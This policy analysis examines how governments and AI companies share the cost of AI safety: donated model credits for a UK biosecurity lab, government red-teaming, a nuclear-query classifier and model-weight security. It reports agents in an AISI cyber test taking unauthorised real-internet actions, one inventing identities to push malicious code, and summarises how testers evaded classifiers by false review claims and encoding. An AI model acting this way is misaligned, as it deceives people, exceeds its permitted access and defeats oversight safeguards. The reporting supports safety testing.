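The lab's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Early warning of an epidemic is close to a pure public good, and few customers besides governments would buy it. Vaccines and treatments have commercial buyers, and a drug company might well pay OpenAI or Anthropic for help designing them. If the lab concentrates on detection, it is therefore more likely to fund work that would not happen otherwise.

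The two AI companies have their own reasons to want better defences. Their models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and an attack traced to one company's model would hurt the others too. The lab prepares the country to cope if the companies' own safeguards fail, but it doesn't remove the danger at its source.

### The Treasury package and NVIDIA's pledge

The lab belongs to a £165m National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65m will strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures for the pathogens that worry officials most. On the same day, HM Treasury announced an additional £120m for AISI, £70m for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, and £60m for AI tools to defend against cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the whole package at £621m, of which these four security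 programmes account for £415m. Much of the rest supports British AI companies, chip design and skills.

The Budget confirmed the biosecurity money and the AISI increase four days later. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the total had by then passed £700m, with additions including a £40m National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

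AISI's £120m is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, and the government did not make it conditional on a company contribution. It is therefore hard to argue that Britain needed companies' help to pay for AI safety. Money was tight. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the cost of government debt an average of £14bn a year above the spring forecast, and the margin against the government's stability rule, which limits borrowing for day-to-day spending, at £15bn in 2029-30. But ministers funded the work because they had decided it was a priority, and the four security programmes together come to less than 3% of that margin, even if the government spent all the money in a single year.

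Ten days before the lab's launch, the American chipmaker NVIDIA pledged $250m in computing power to AI safety research in the UK. The pledge runs for five years and provides capacity rather than grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it is worth about £186m, or £37m a year on average. One year's share is over seven times the £5m in credits that AWS offered the Alignment Project.

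Imperial College and two research groups led by Oxford University and University College London are to take part, studying the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the security of models that anyone can download. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's abilities and safety must improve together, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

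British cloud companies will supply the computing, but NVIDIA had not settled which ones or on what terms. It could pay them the full price, sell them cheaper chips or ask them to absorb part of the cost, and each option would cost NVIDIA a different amount. Carrillo (2026) called the pledge a donation in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, an article for Imperial's student newspaper. That seems the right word, because no published term gives the government a share in running the scheme.

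NVIDIA's computing is more flexible than model credits. Safety researchers can use it to train small models, or to run a downloadable model and examine its internal workings. Model credits normally only let them send requests to a company's model and read the replies, as any customer does. This difference matters a lot for research into why models misbehave, but it may not matter much for a biosecurity laboratory that mostly wants to use good models.

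### How much budget room the credits create

Credits free up public money only if they replace something the state would have bought. The lab has no record of use yet, so the following figures are all assumptions. Suppose it uses £120m of the £200m (60%), that it would have bought only £30m of that without the gift, and that supplying the credits costs the companies 40% of the list price.

| Ways to value the credits (assumed figures) | Amount |
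|---|---|
| Credits offered, at list price | £200m |
| Credits used, at list price | £120m |
| Cost to the companies | £48m |
| Cash that the lab saves | £30m |

The credits save the public budget £30m, or 15% of the headline figure. The lab uses another £90m of credits on AI it would not otherwise have bought, which may be very useful but saves taxpayers nothing. The remaining £80m of credits expires.

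The companies provide two thirds of the lab's £300m if their contribution is valued at list price. That contribution would cost them only £48m, about a third of what they and the government would spend between them.

The gift can still be worthwhile. The lab would have paid £30m for part of what it receives, so the total benefit exceeds the companies' £48m cost if the extra use is worth more than £18m. That is 20p for every pound of list price, a fairly low bar. An arrangement can therefore create a good deal of value while adding very little fiscal space.

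These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the companies' machines would otherwise stand idle, supplying the credits costs them little more than electricity. If capacity is so short that they have to turn away paying customers, the cost comes closer to the full £120m, and the extra use would have to be worth its full list price. The cash saving could also be smaller than £30m, because large customers often negotiate discounts. A one-third discount would reduce the saving to £20m. But if the lab needed all £120m of AI and the government would have paid for it, the saving would be £120m.

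The government is best placed to know that last figure. It could ask the lab to draw up a budget as if the credits did not exist, then compare it with what the lab uses. The result would be imperfect, since people overestimate what they would have spent on something they got for free, but it would still be a better guide than the list price.

### The bill after the credits run out

If the lab spreads its use evenly over five years, it will consume £24m of AI a year and save £6m a year. By the end, its staff will have designed their work around that level of use. If they continue at the same prices, the state will pay £24m a year, which is £18m more than it would have paid without the gift. That extra cost would cancel out the £30m saving in 20 months.

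If the government's £100m also has to last five years, the lab has £20m a year in cash for everything, including staff, buildings and experiments. An AI bill of £24m would exceed its current annual cash budget.

The bill might be smaller, because the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly and the same work could cost much less in 2031. But researchers don't usually want the same models as five years ago, and the newest ones are expensive. The lab could also keep only the work worth paying for. That would be sensible, but awkward if a hospital network or a vaccine programme had come to rely on the rest.

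Heller's warning about unpredictable grants applies here, and the credits add a complication. A programme can look elsewhere for money when a cash grant ends, but when credits end it is short of a particular company's product, and that company sets the price.

### What the lab could not simply buy

The best argument for the partnership is probably that it could give the lab access to less restricted models and dedicated technical support. AI companies train their public models to refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens because the answers could help an attacker, but someone designing a vaccine or a detection test may need to ask the same questions. A company will lift those restrictions only for people it trusts, and a laboratory that works closely with the government's health and defence scientists can offer more assurance than most customers. Dedicated technical support is also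 hard to buy at list price, since the people who know a model best work for its developer.

Credits also have some practical advantages over cash. Researchers don't have to defend each purchase, so they can try ideas that probably won't work. During an outbreak, the lab could use more credits within hours without an emergency request to the Treasury, provided the companies have the capacity. A minister also can't move credits to another purpose, as can happen with cash budgets. In 2015-16 and 2016-17, the Treasury let the National Health Service shift more than £1bn from capital investment to day-to-day spending.

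This protection also means the lab cannot use the credits to hire a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. If laboratory testing turns out to be the bottleneck, more AI-generated vaccine candidates will only lengthen the queue, so some of the £200m could go unused, however good the models are.

The government could also have asked for access and paid for its use of the models in cash. The announcement presents the access and the credits together, but restricted models don't have to be free to use. Paying would have given the lab more bargaining power, because a customer can take its money to a competitor. Public money could therefore replace the credits more easily than any other part of the deal, even though they account for most of the deal's stated value. The access has no separate price and may well be worth more than the credits.

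### Dependence on suppliers

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" on the day the government launched a laboratory that would rely on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury package does fund alternatives, including £60m for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £18m for a chip design academy (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). These investments won't produce a British rival to the leading American models in time for the lab's first projects.

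The lab could lose access to a model simply because AI companies often replace their models and eventually switch the old ones off. If the lab has spent a year proving that a detection system built on one model raises few false alarms, it has to repeat much of that work on the next model. The lab could also lose access if a company tightened its rules on biological research after an incident elsewhere, or if the US government restricted what the company could offer abroad.

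Having two main suppliers reduces the danger. The lab can run the same task on both companies' models and keep whichever works better, and access to Google DeepMind's models would give it a third option. It can also keep its data and tests in a form that works with any model. If the terms allow, it can use some of OpenAI's computing credits to run models that it controls. These precautions all take staff time, which the lab will have to pay for out of the £100m in cash.

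NVIDIA's pledge creates a different kind of dependence. The cloud companies will be British, but they will run on NVIDIA's technology, and software written for one company's chips can take considerable work to move to another's. *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, published by NVIDIA, presents the company's technology as the means by which Britain becomes "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Making its own AI on NVIDIA's hardware gives a country more control than renting finished models, but leaves it dependent on NVIDIA.

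### What the companies gain in publicity

Like the AWS credits in the Alignment Project, these contributions may win the companies future customers. Vaccine research could lead to contracts with drug companies, and NVIDIA combined its pledge with plans to invest in five British start-ups, two of which develop AI models for biology. The companies' net cost may therefore be below even the £48m in the example, though the contributions can still be valuable to the public.

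The association with government may matter more to the companies than future sales. The Treasury called their support "a vote of confidence" in Britain's AI talent, but the partnership also lends the companies the government's endorsement. The announcement came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which increased pressure on governments to regulate, as Hürriyet Daily News noted. A role in protecting the country from pandemics is useful to a company facing possible regulation. There is no evidence that this was their motive, and the companies were already interested in biological risks.

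A greater concern is that suppliers could withdraw the lab's credits and access if it finds something unwelcome. Its remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so it may discover that a supplier's model gives an attacker real help. The lab should then warn the company and the government at once, and perhaps the public later. Neither the government nor the companies have published terms that protect the lab's credits and access in such a case. An honest supplier would lose nothing by giving a written guarantee, and without one the public would have some reason to doubt the lab's independence.

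The government could also publish how many credits the lab uses each year and at what price. Ministers have little incentive to, because "up to £300m" sounds more impressive in an announcement than any figure in the table above.

### What private finance did for public budgets

Governments have much longer experience with partnerships that build roads, schools and hospitals. Usually, a private company pays for construction and runs the asset for 20 to 30 years, and the state or the users pay it back over that time. Governments have often defended these deals by arguing that they free public money for other uses.

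Engel, Fischer and Galetovic rejected that argument in *The Basic Public Finance of Public–Private Partnerships*. The revenue a government gives up later offsets the money it saves by not paying for construction. For example, a road might cost £100m and collect tolls worth £100m in today's money, after running costs. If the state borrows to build the road, it owes £100m and collects £100m. If a company builds the road and keeps the tolls, the state owes nothing and collects nothing. The net effect on the public finances is the same, although the partnership appears to save £100m in the first year.

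The result is much the same for a hospital or prison, which earns no tolls, because the state pays for it through annual charges, as with Heller's leased road. *Finance and Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) therefore recommended that governments record such projects in their accounts the same way as public ones.

A partnership can still help the budget if, as Heller also noted, the private company is more efficient. If a company could build and run the £100m road for £90m, competition for the contract could pass some of the £10m saving to the public. Engel and colleagues trace much of the potential saving to bundling, which makes one company responsible for both construction and operation. A builder that must maintain a road for 25 years has a reason to lay a surface that lasts. Bundling works only when the government can write objective performance standards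 into the contract, because otherwise the company can save money by letting quality slip.

Engel and colleagues also worry less than many critics about the higher cost of private finance. They attribute it to badly designed contracts combined with the companies' incentives to cut costs. With a well-designed contract, they argue, the extra cost may be a fair price for greater efficiency. This is reasonable in theory, but it makes the case for partnerships depend on achieving those efficiency gains.

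British evidence on those gains is thin. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) examined the Private Finance Initiative, which public bodies had used since the 1990s, and its successor. The UK had over 700 such deals in operation, with a capital value of about £60bn. Annual charges had reached £10.3bn in 2016-17, and the state was due to pay another £199bn by the 2040s even if it signed no new deals. The £199bn also covers maintenance, inflation and, in some contracts, services such as cleaning, so it isn't directly comparable with the £60bn. But private finance could cost 2% to 3.75% more than state borrowing, as Construction Enquirer's *NAO challenges value of PFI contracts* (2018) reported from the audit.

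In return, the state seems to have got more predictable construction costs and better maintenance. Five of the eight departments that answered the National Audit Office's question thought private finance gave more certainty about construction costs, though early results from a school-building programme showed little or no effect on the costs themselves. Most departments that could answer thought maintenance standards were higher, because the contracts prevented managers from cutting the maintenance budget. Earlier work on hospitals had found no improvement in operating efficiency. The National Audit Office took no view on overall value for money and complained that data on the benefits were still lacking more than two decades after the scheme began.

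Accounting helps explain why the deals were popular anyway. Most of the debt did not appear in the official figures for government borrowing, and most deals did not count against a department's budget at the start. Five of six departments told the auditors that their capital budgets could not have covered the new investment without private finance. In the first 12 years, private finance gave the health department about £0.9bn a year in extra investment, some £0.5bn a year more than it was paying out on completed projects. The department later used the scheme much less, but the old contracts still cost it more than £2bn a year, which left less money for anything else.

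### How donated credits differ

The state has to repay private finance, but it has announced no obligation to repay the lab's credits. The £30m saving in the example is therefore real, though small.

A private finance contract leaves the state with more at the end, though. After 25 or 30 years, the state typically has a hospital or school that the company has had to keep in good repair. When the credits run out, the lab keeps its discoveries, software and trained staff, but it owns none of the machines or models it used. The state can also insist on the standard of service it is paying for during the contract. Donors usually promise less, and the lab's terms of service are not public.

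The lab's later costs are also harder to see than those of private finance projects. Private finance commitments were absent from the main debt figures, but the Treasury published the future charges for every project, so auditors could add them up to £199bn. Nobody has a legal duty to pay for the lab's AI after the credits end, so no official list of future charges will include that cost. The £24m a year in the example would arise because the lab had come to rely on the AI, and it would reach the Treasury as a request for new money.

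Engel and colleagues' condition about performance standards suggests that the government could protect itself with a contract for the suppliers' service. The contract could set standards for capacity during an outbreak, require notice before a model is withdrawn and cap the price once the free period ends. It couldn't specify discoveries, because nobody knows in advance what the lab will find. The companies may resist a price cap, since they don't know what their costs will be in five years, but the government would have more bargaining power before the lab depends on them than afterwards.

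The government will also have to decide who pays when the credits end. It could use taxes, seek the philanthropic money the Cabinet Office hopes for, or charge AI companies a compulsory fee, as drug regulators charge the companies whose products they review. The lab could plan for any of these, but it would need to know which before it hires permanent staff for work that it can afford only with the credits.

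## Government testing of company models, which pools access and classified knowledge

Governments also test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The companies provide access to the models, and the governments provide testers and knowledge of threats, some of it classified. The most recent announcements of testing agreements mention no payments between them. Testing seems to depend much less on money than the Alignment Project or the AI Biosecurity Lab does, and more on what each side is willing to share.

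Companies have given government testers extensive access to their models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave UK AISI versions of its models without some of their guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users for biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar access, including live scores from its classifiers, which are AI systems that sort content into categories. Real attackers lack this access, so testers may find some flaws that no attacker would have reached, but the access also lets a small team find far more in a few weeks.

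Governments contribute specialists in subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and intelligence. UK AISI reports having over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that only such institutions and the agencies they work with have the expertise to test for national security risks. That is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for ordinary software security, which companies can hire specialist firms to test.

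The companies also get an outside check they can cite. OpenAI wrote that such analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". Officials see what the newest models can do before the public does, without having to build their own.

### The agreements

Google DeepMind has worked with the UK's AISI since the institute's creation in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share staff and research (UK AISI, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). The American institute, later renamed CAISI, announced its first agreements with companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

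CAISI added three more companies in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

| Date | Parties | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AISI and Google DeepMind | Testing of the company's most capable models |
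| April 2024 | The UK and US institutes | Joint tests, shared access to models and exchange of staff |
| August 2024 | CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | Research and testing, on terms since renegotiated |
| February 2025 | CAISI and Scale AI | Joint development of tests |
| December 2025 | AISI and Google DeepMind | Shared models, data and ideas, with joint publications |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, including in classified settings |
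| May 2026 | AISI and Microsoft | Research on dangerous abilities, safeguards and sensitive conversations |

By late October 2026, CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). All its agreements in the table predate the change.

The announced terms are loose. CAISI may test models before public release, and staff from other agencies can take part. NIST notes that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests a common practice rather than a requirement. Google DeepMind and AISI will study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how chatbots affect people's wellbeing and how AI may change the labour market. Microsoft will work with CAISI on better ways to provoke failures in models. UK AISI's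 *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls for "two-way collaboration" but sets no timetable. None of the announcements from December 2025 onwards specifies how many models a company must submit, how long the testers get, or what happens if the company refuses.

Google DeepMind and AISI plan joint reports, and Microsoft promised to share what it learns, but the announcements don't make clear whether a government can publish a result that the company wants to keep private.

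If the tests find a flaw, the company decides what to do. NIST expects the exchange of information to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can fix the flaw, delay the release or go ahead anyway. A government may be able to act under other laws, but the announced terms give it no power to stop a release.

### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The best evidence that this cooperation benefits the public is that companies have repaired flaws the testing found. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that at first looked harmless because OpenAI's other defences blocked attempts to exploit them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker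 control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer many forbidden requests. By the end, the testers could still find such jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the company would probably notice and ban anyone who tried this on the public product.

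Government testers could get past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, which Anthropic patched. The testers also encoded harmful conversations in a way that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe, so their accounts can't show how many flaws remain. UK AISI endorsed both accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and their technical detail makes them more credible than a general statement that testing went well. But neither company describes a delayed release, and CAISI carried out its attacks on ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released it. Responding to the findings took engineering time, probably quite a lot in Anthropic's case, but the accounts don't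 show what a company would do if a test threatened an important launch.

It is also unclear how much of this work needed a government. OpenAI already uses commercial testers such as Irregular, and one of them might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If so, CAISI's work partly spared OpenAI the expense of hiring a tester. Tests for biological misuse are harder to buy because they need people who understand both AI and dangerous pathogens, though OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards.

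CAISI's work with Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, is closer to the shared test suite in the earlier example. CAISI and Scale produced DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

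Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more reliable but harder for outsiders to check. Scale also has a commercial interest in the result and told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any area the government cares about.

### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, have together built a classifier that flags conversations in which someone may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Students, engineers and doctors ask Anthropic's Claude models about nuclear physics for ordinary reasons, so blocking the whole subject would do a lot of harm.

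Anthropic could not build a good filter alone because some of the knowledge needed to tell a worrying question from an innocent one is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has that knowledge but does not run Claude or see its users' conversations, which Anthropic has to keep private. The partners therefore had to build and test the filter without showing each other their most sensitive information.

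In April 2024, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a year of attacks on Claude models in a secure environment to learn what the models might reveal. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that company staff could see it without breaching secrecy rules, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and the partners repeated the process.

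The filter caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only mistakes were therefore missed weapons prompts. These were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, so weapons prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if the total was close to 300. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time, so a perfect score on such a small sample is weak evidence. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations and 20 dangerous ones, a filter that caught 19 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would give reviewers about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 50 for each real case.

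The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing current affairs. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid. Anthropic published no accuracy figures for live use.

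When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, the company was testing it on some of Claude's traffic. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since extended the filter to all conversations, or whether the NNSA still helps to update it.

The filter would protect the public more if other companies had one too, because someone Claude refuses can try a rival's model. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Anthropic also had something to gain from the partnership besides safety. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the work grew out of efforts to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, where the government is the only customer.

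The case that a project needed government involvement is stronger for the filter than for any other joint work described so far. Anthropic could not have bought the NNSA's list, though it could have paid for more testers or computing by itself.

### Companies decide what testers see

The main weakness of voluntary testing is that companies can withdraw their models. AISI appears to have lost access to several models in September 2026, weeks after one of its tests went wrong.

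In late July AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the agents access to the internet and switched off the safeguards that stop them from hacking. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

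AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. OpenAI (2026) noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. OpenAI then began to review how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests, and Anthropic paused some external cyber tests. Both responses were sensible, but they also gave the companies more control over how others test their models.

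In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had not taken part in the checks before an Anthropic release. Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. But Ticong pointed out that Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when AISI tested it. The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

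The July incident may have made the companies more cautious, but the timing is the only public evidence for that. Whatever the reason, AISI lost the chance to check an important claim before Mythos 5.1 was released. Anthropic reported that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

The relationship survived. On 23 October AISI published a further report on the July incident, and Anthropic released its own assessment alongside it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". On 24 October the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which both companies were supporting. Their support gave ministers a reason to limit their complaints about missing models, though nobody has shown that it affected the ministers'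 response.

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that cooperation gives testers more than the law probably would. A company that had to submit its models might hand over only the public version, while OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered safeguard designs, unprotected models and frequent contact with their engineers, which helped testers find the flaws described above. This is a good argument for keeping only some cooperation voluntary. A law could leave deeper access to negotiation but require companies to submit every frontier model for a basic test, in which case AISI would have done at least a basic test of Mythos 5.1.

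### Mistaking a test for approval

Companies can also cite government testing in ways that make it sound like approval. In describing how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic names AISI and CAISI among the independent organisations that have tested its models. This is accurate, but it doesn't show what the testers found or whether they thought a model was safe to release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because companies do not hire or pay AISI and CAISI as they would a vendor, though they do choose whether to give them access. AISI has also never presented its work as certification. Its stated purposes, helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers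 improve their security, are worthwhile, but the work does not assure customers that a product is safe.

Publishing the results would clear up much of the confusion, but CAISI has stopped doing so. Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

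CAISI could use more money. It gets $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more. The request suggests that companies value competent government testers, but a centre that depends on industry lobbying for its budget may find it harder to criticise the industry.

The White House has set up a separate scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Officials measure those abilities with a classified test. If a model passes a secret threshold, they ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to its first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the government had finalised the details in August.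 It had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with long-term government funding check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. This would take more time and staff, but it would allow some independent scrutiny without publishing a test that could help attackers.

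In September, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that works closely with a government also takes a risk, as Anthropic found in 2026. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases this account on the later court opinion.

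Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Three days later a senior official ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon had issued two parallel designations, and the courts reached conflicting decisions on them. A federal court in California ruled on one, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the problem.

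On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision conflicted with the California ruling and gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

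The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for safety partnerships. Anthropic can add a nuclear filter to Claude, and repair it when testers find a flaw, only because it keeps control of its models after selling access to them. A military customer may see that control as a danger, since a supplier could restrict a system during a war. The case concerned limits on military use, not safety filters, but a company can't easily give up one kind of control and keep the other.

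The dispute does not seem to have ended Anthropic's safety work with the rest of the government. Two months after the designation, MeriTalk described CAISI's agreement with Anthropic as renegotiated rather than cancelled. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the new hacking tests in August, while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The nuclear filter involves a different department, and there is no public sign that the NNSA withdrew from it.

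Other companies may still become more cautious about sharing information, as Ball feared. The Pentagon dispute arose from a sales contract, so a developer could avoid that risk by offering its models for testing and refusing military work. But one government department could still vouch for the company while another warned customers against it. A company would have more to lose from such a dispute if it also relied on the government to protect its models from foreign spies.

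## Proposals to share the cost of protecting AI companies from state attackers

Foreign spies have good reason to steal a leading AI model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards with little computing power. The weights can represent billions of dollars of research, so the company has good reason to guard them, but it would bear only part of the damage from a theft. A hostile state could use the model to attack other countries' computer networks. If the weights then leaked, criminals could do the same, and most of their victims would not be the company's customers.

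Suppose, using invented figures, that better security would cost a company $400m a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $4bn, the protection is worth only $200m a year to the company, so it won't buy it. If a theft would also do $20bn of harm to everyone else, the protection is worth $1.2bn a year in total. A subsidy of just over $200m a year would change the company's decision. A law requiring the protection would also change it, at little cost to taxpayers, so supporters of a partnership have to explain what it would achieve that a law wouldn't.

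Competition gives companies another reason to limit their spending on security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told the US government that AI developers are racing one another (IFP, 2025). A developer that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. An attacker can also pick the least protected of several companies with similar models. One company's spending may then just lead attackers to target a rival, and the public gets the full benefit only if all the leading companies are well protected.

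Spies can also do a lot of damage without stealing a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal the research ideas behind a model, and a person could pass on some of those ideas in a short conversation. Locked buildings and encryption don't help much against a trusted employee, and an American court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

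### The five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for measuring AI companies' security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a company could probably keep out. Gekker and colleagues estimated how long companies would need to reach SL3, SL4 and SL5.

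| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | About 1 year, with private money |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 2 to 3 years, with private money |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least 5 years, with government help |

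*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at the top security level, SL5, as having expertise years ahead of anything public. In September 2024, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put every company below SL3. A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most of them at SL2 or SL3.

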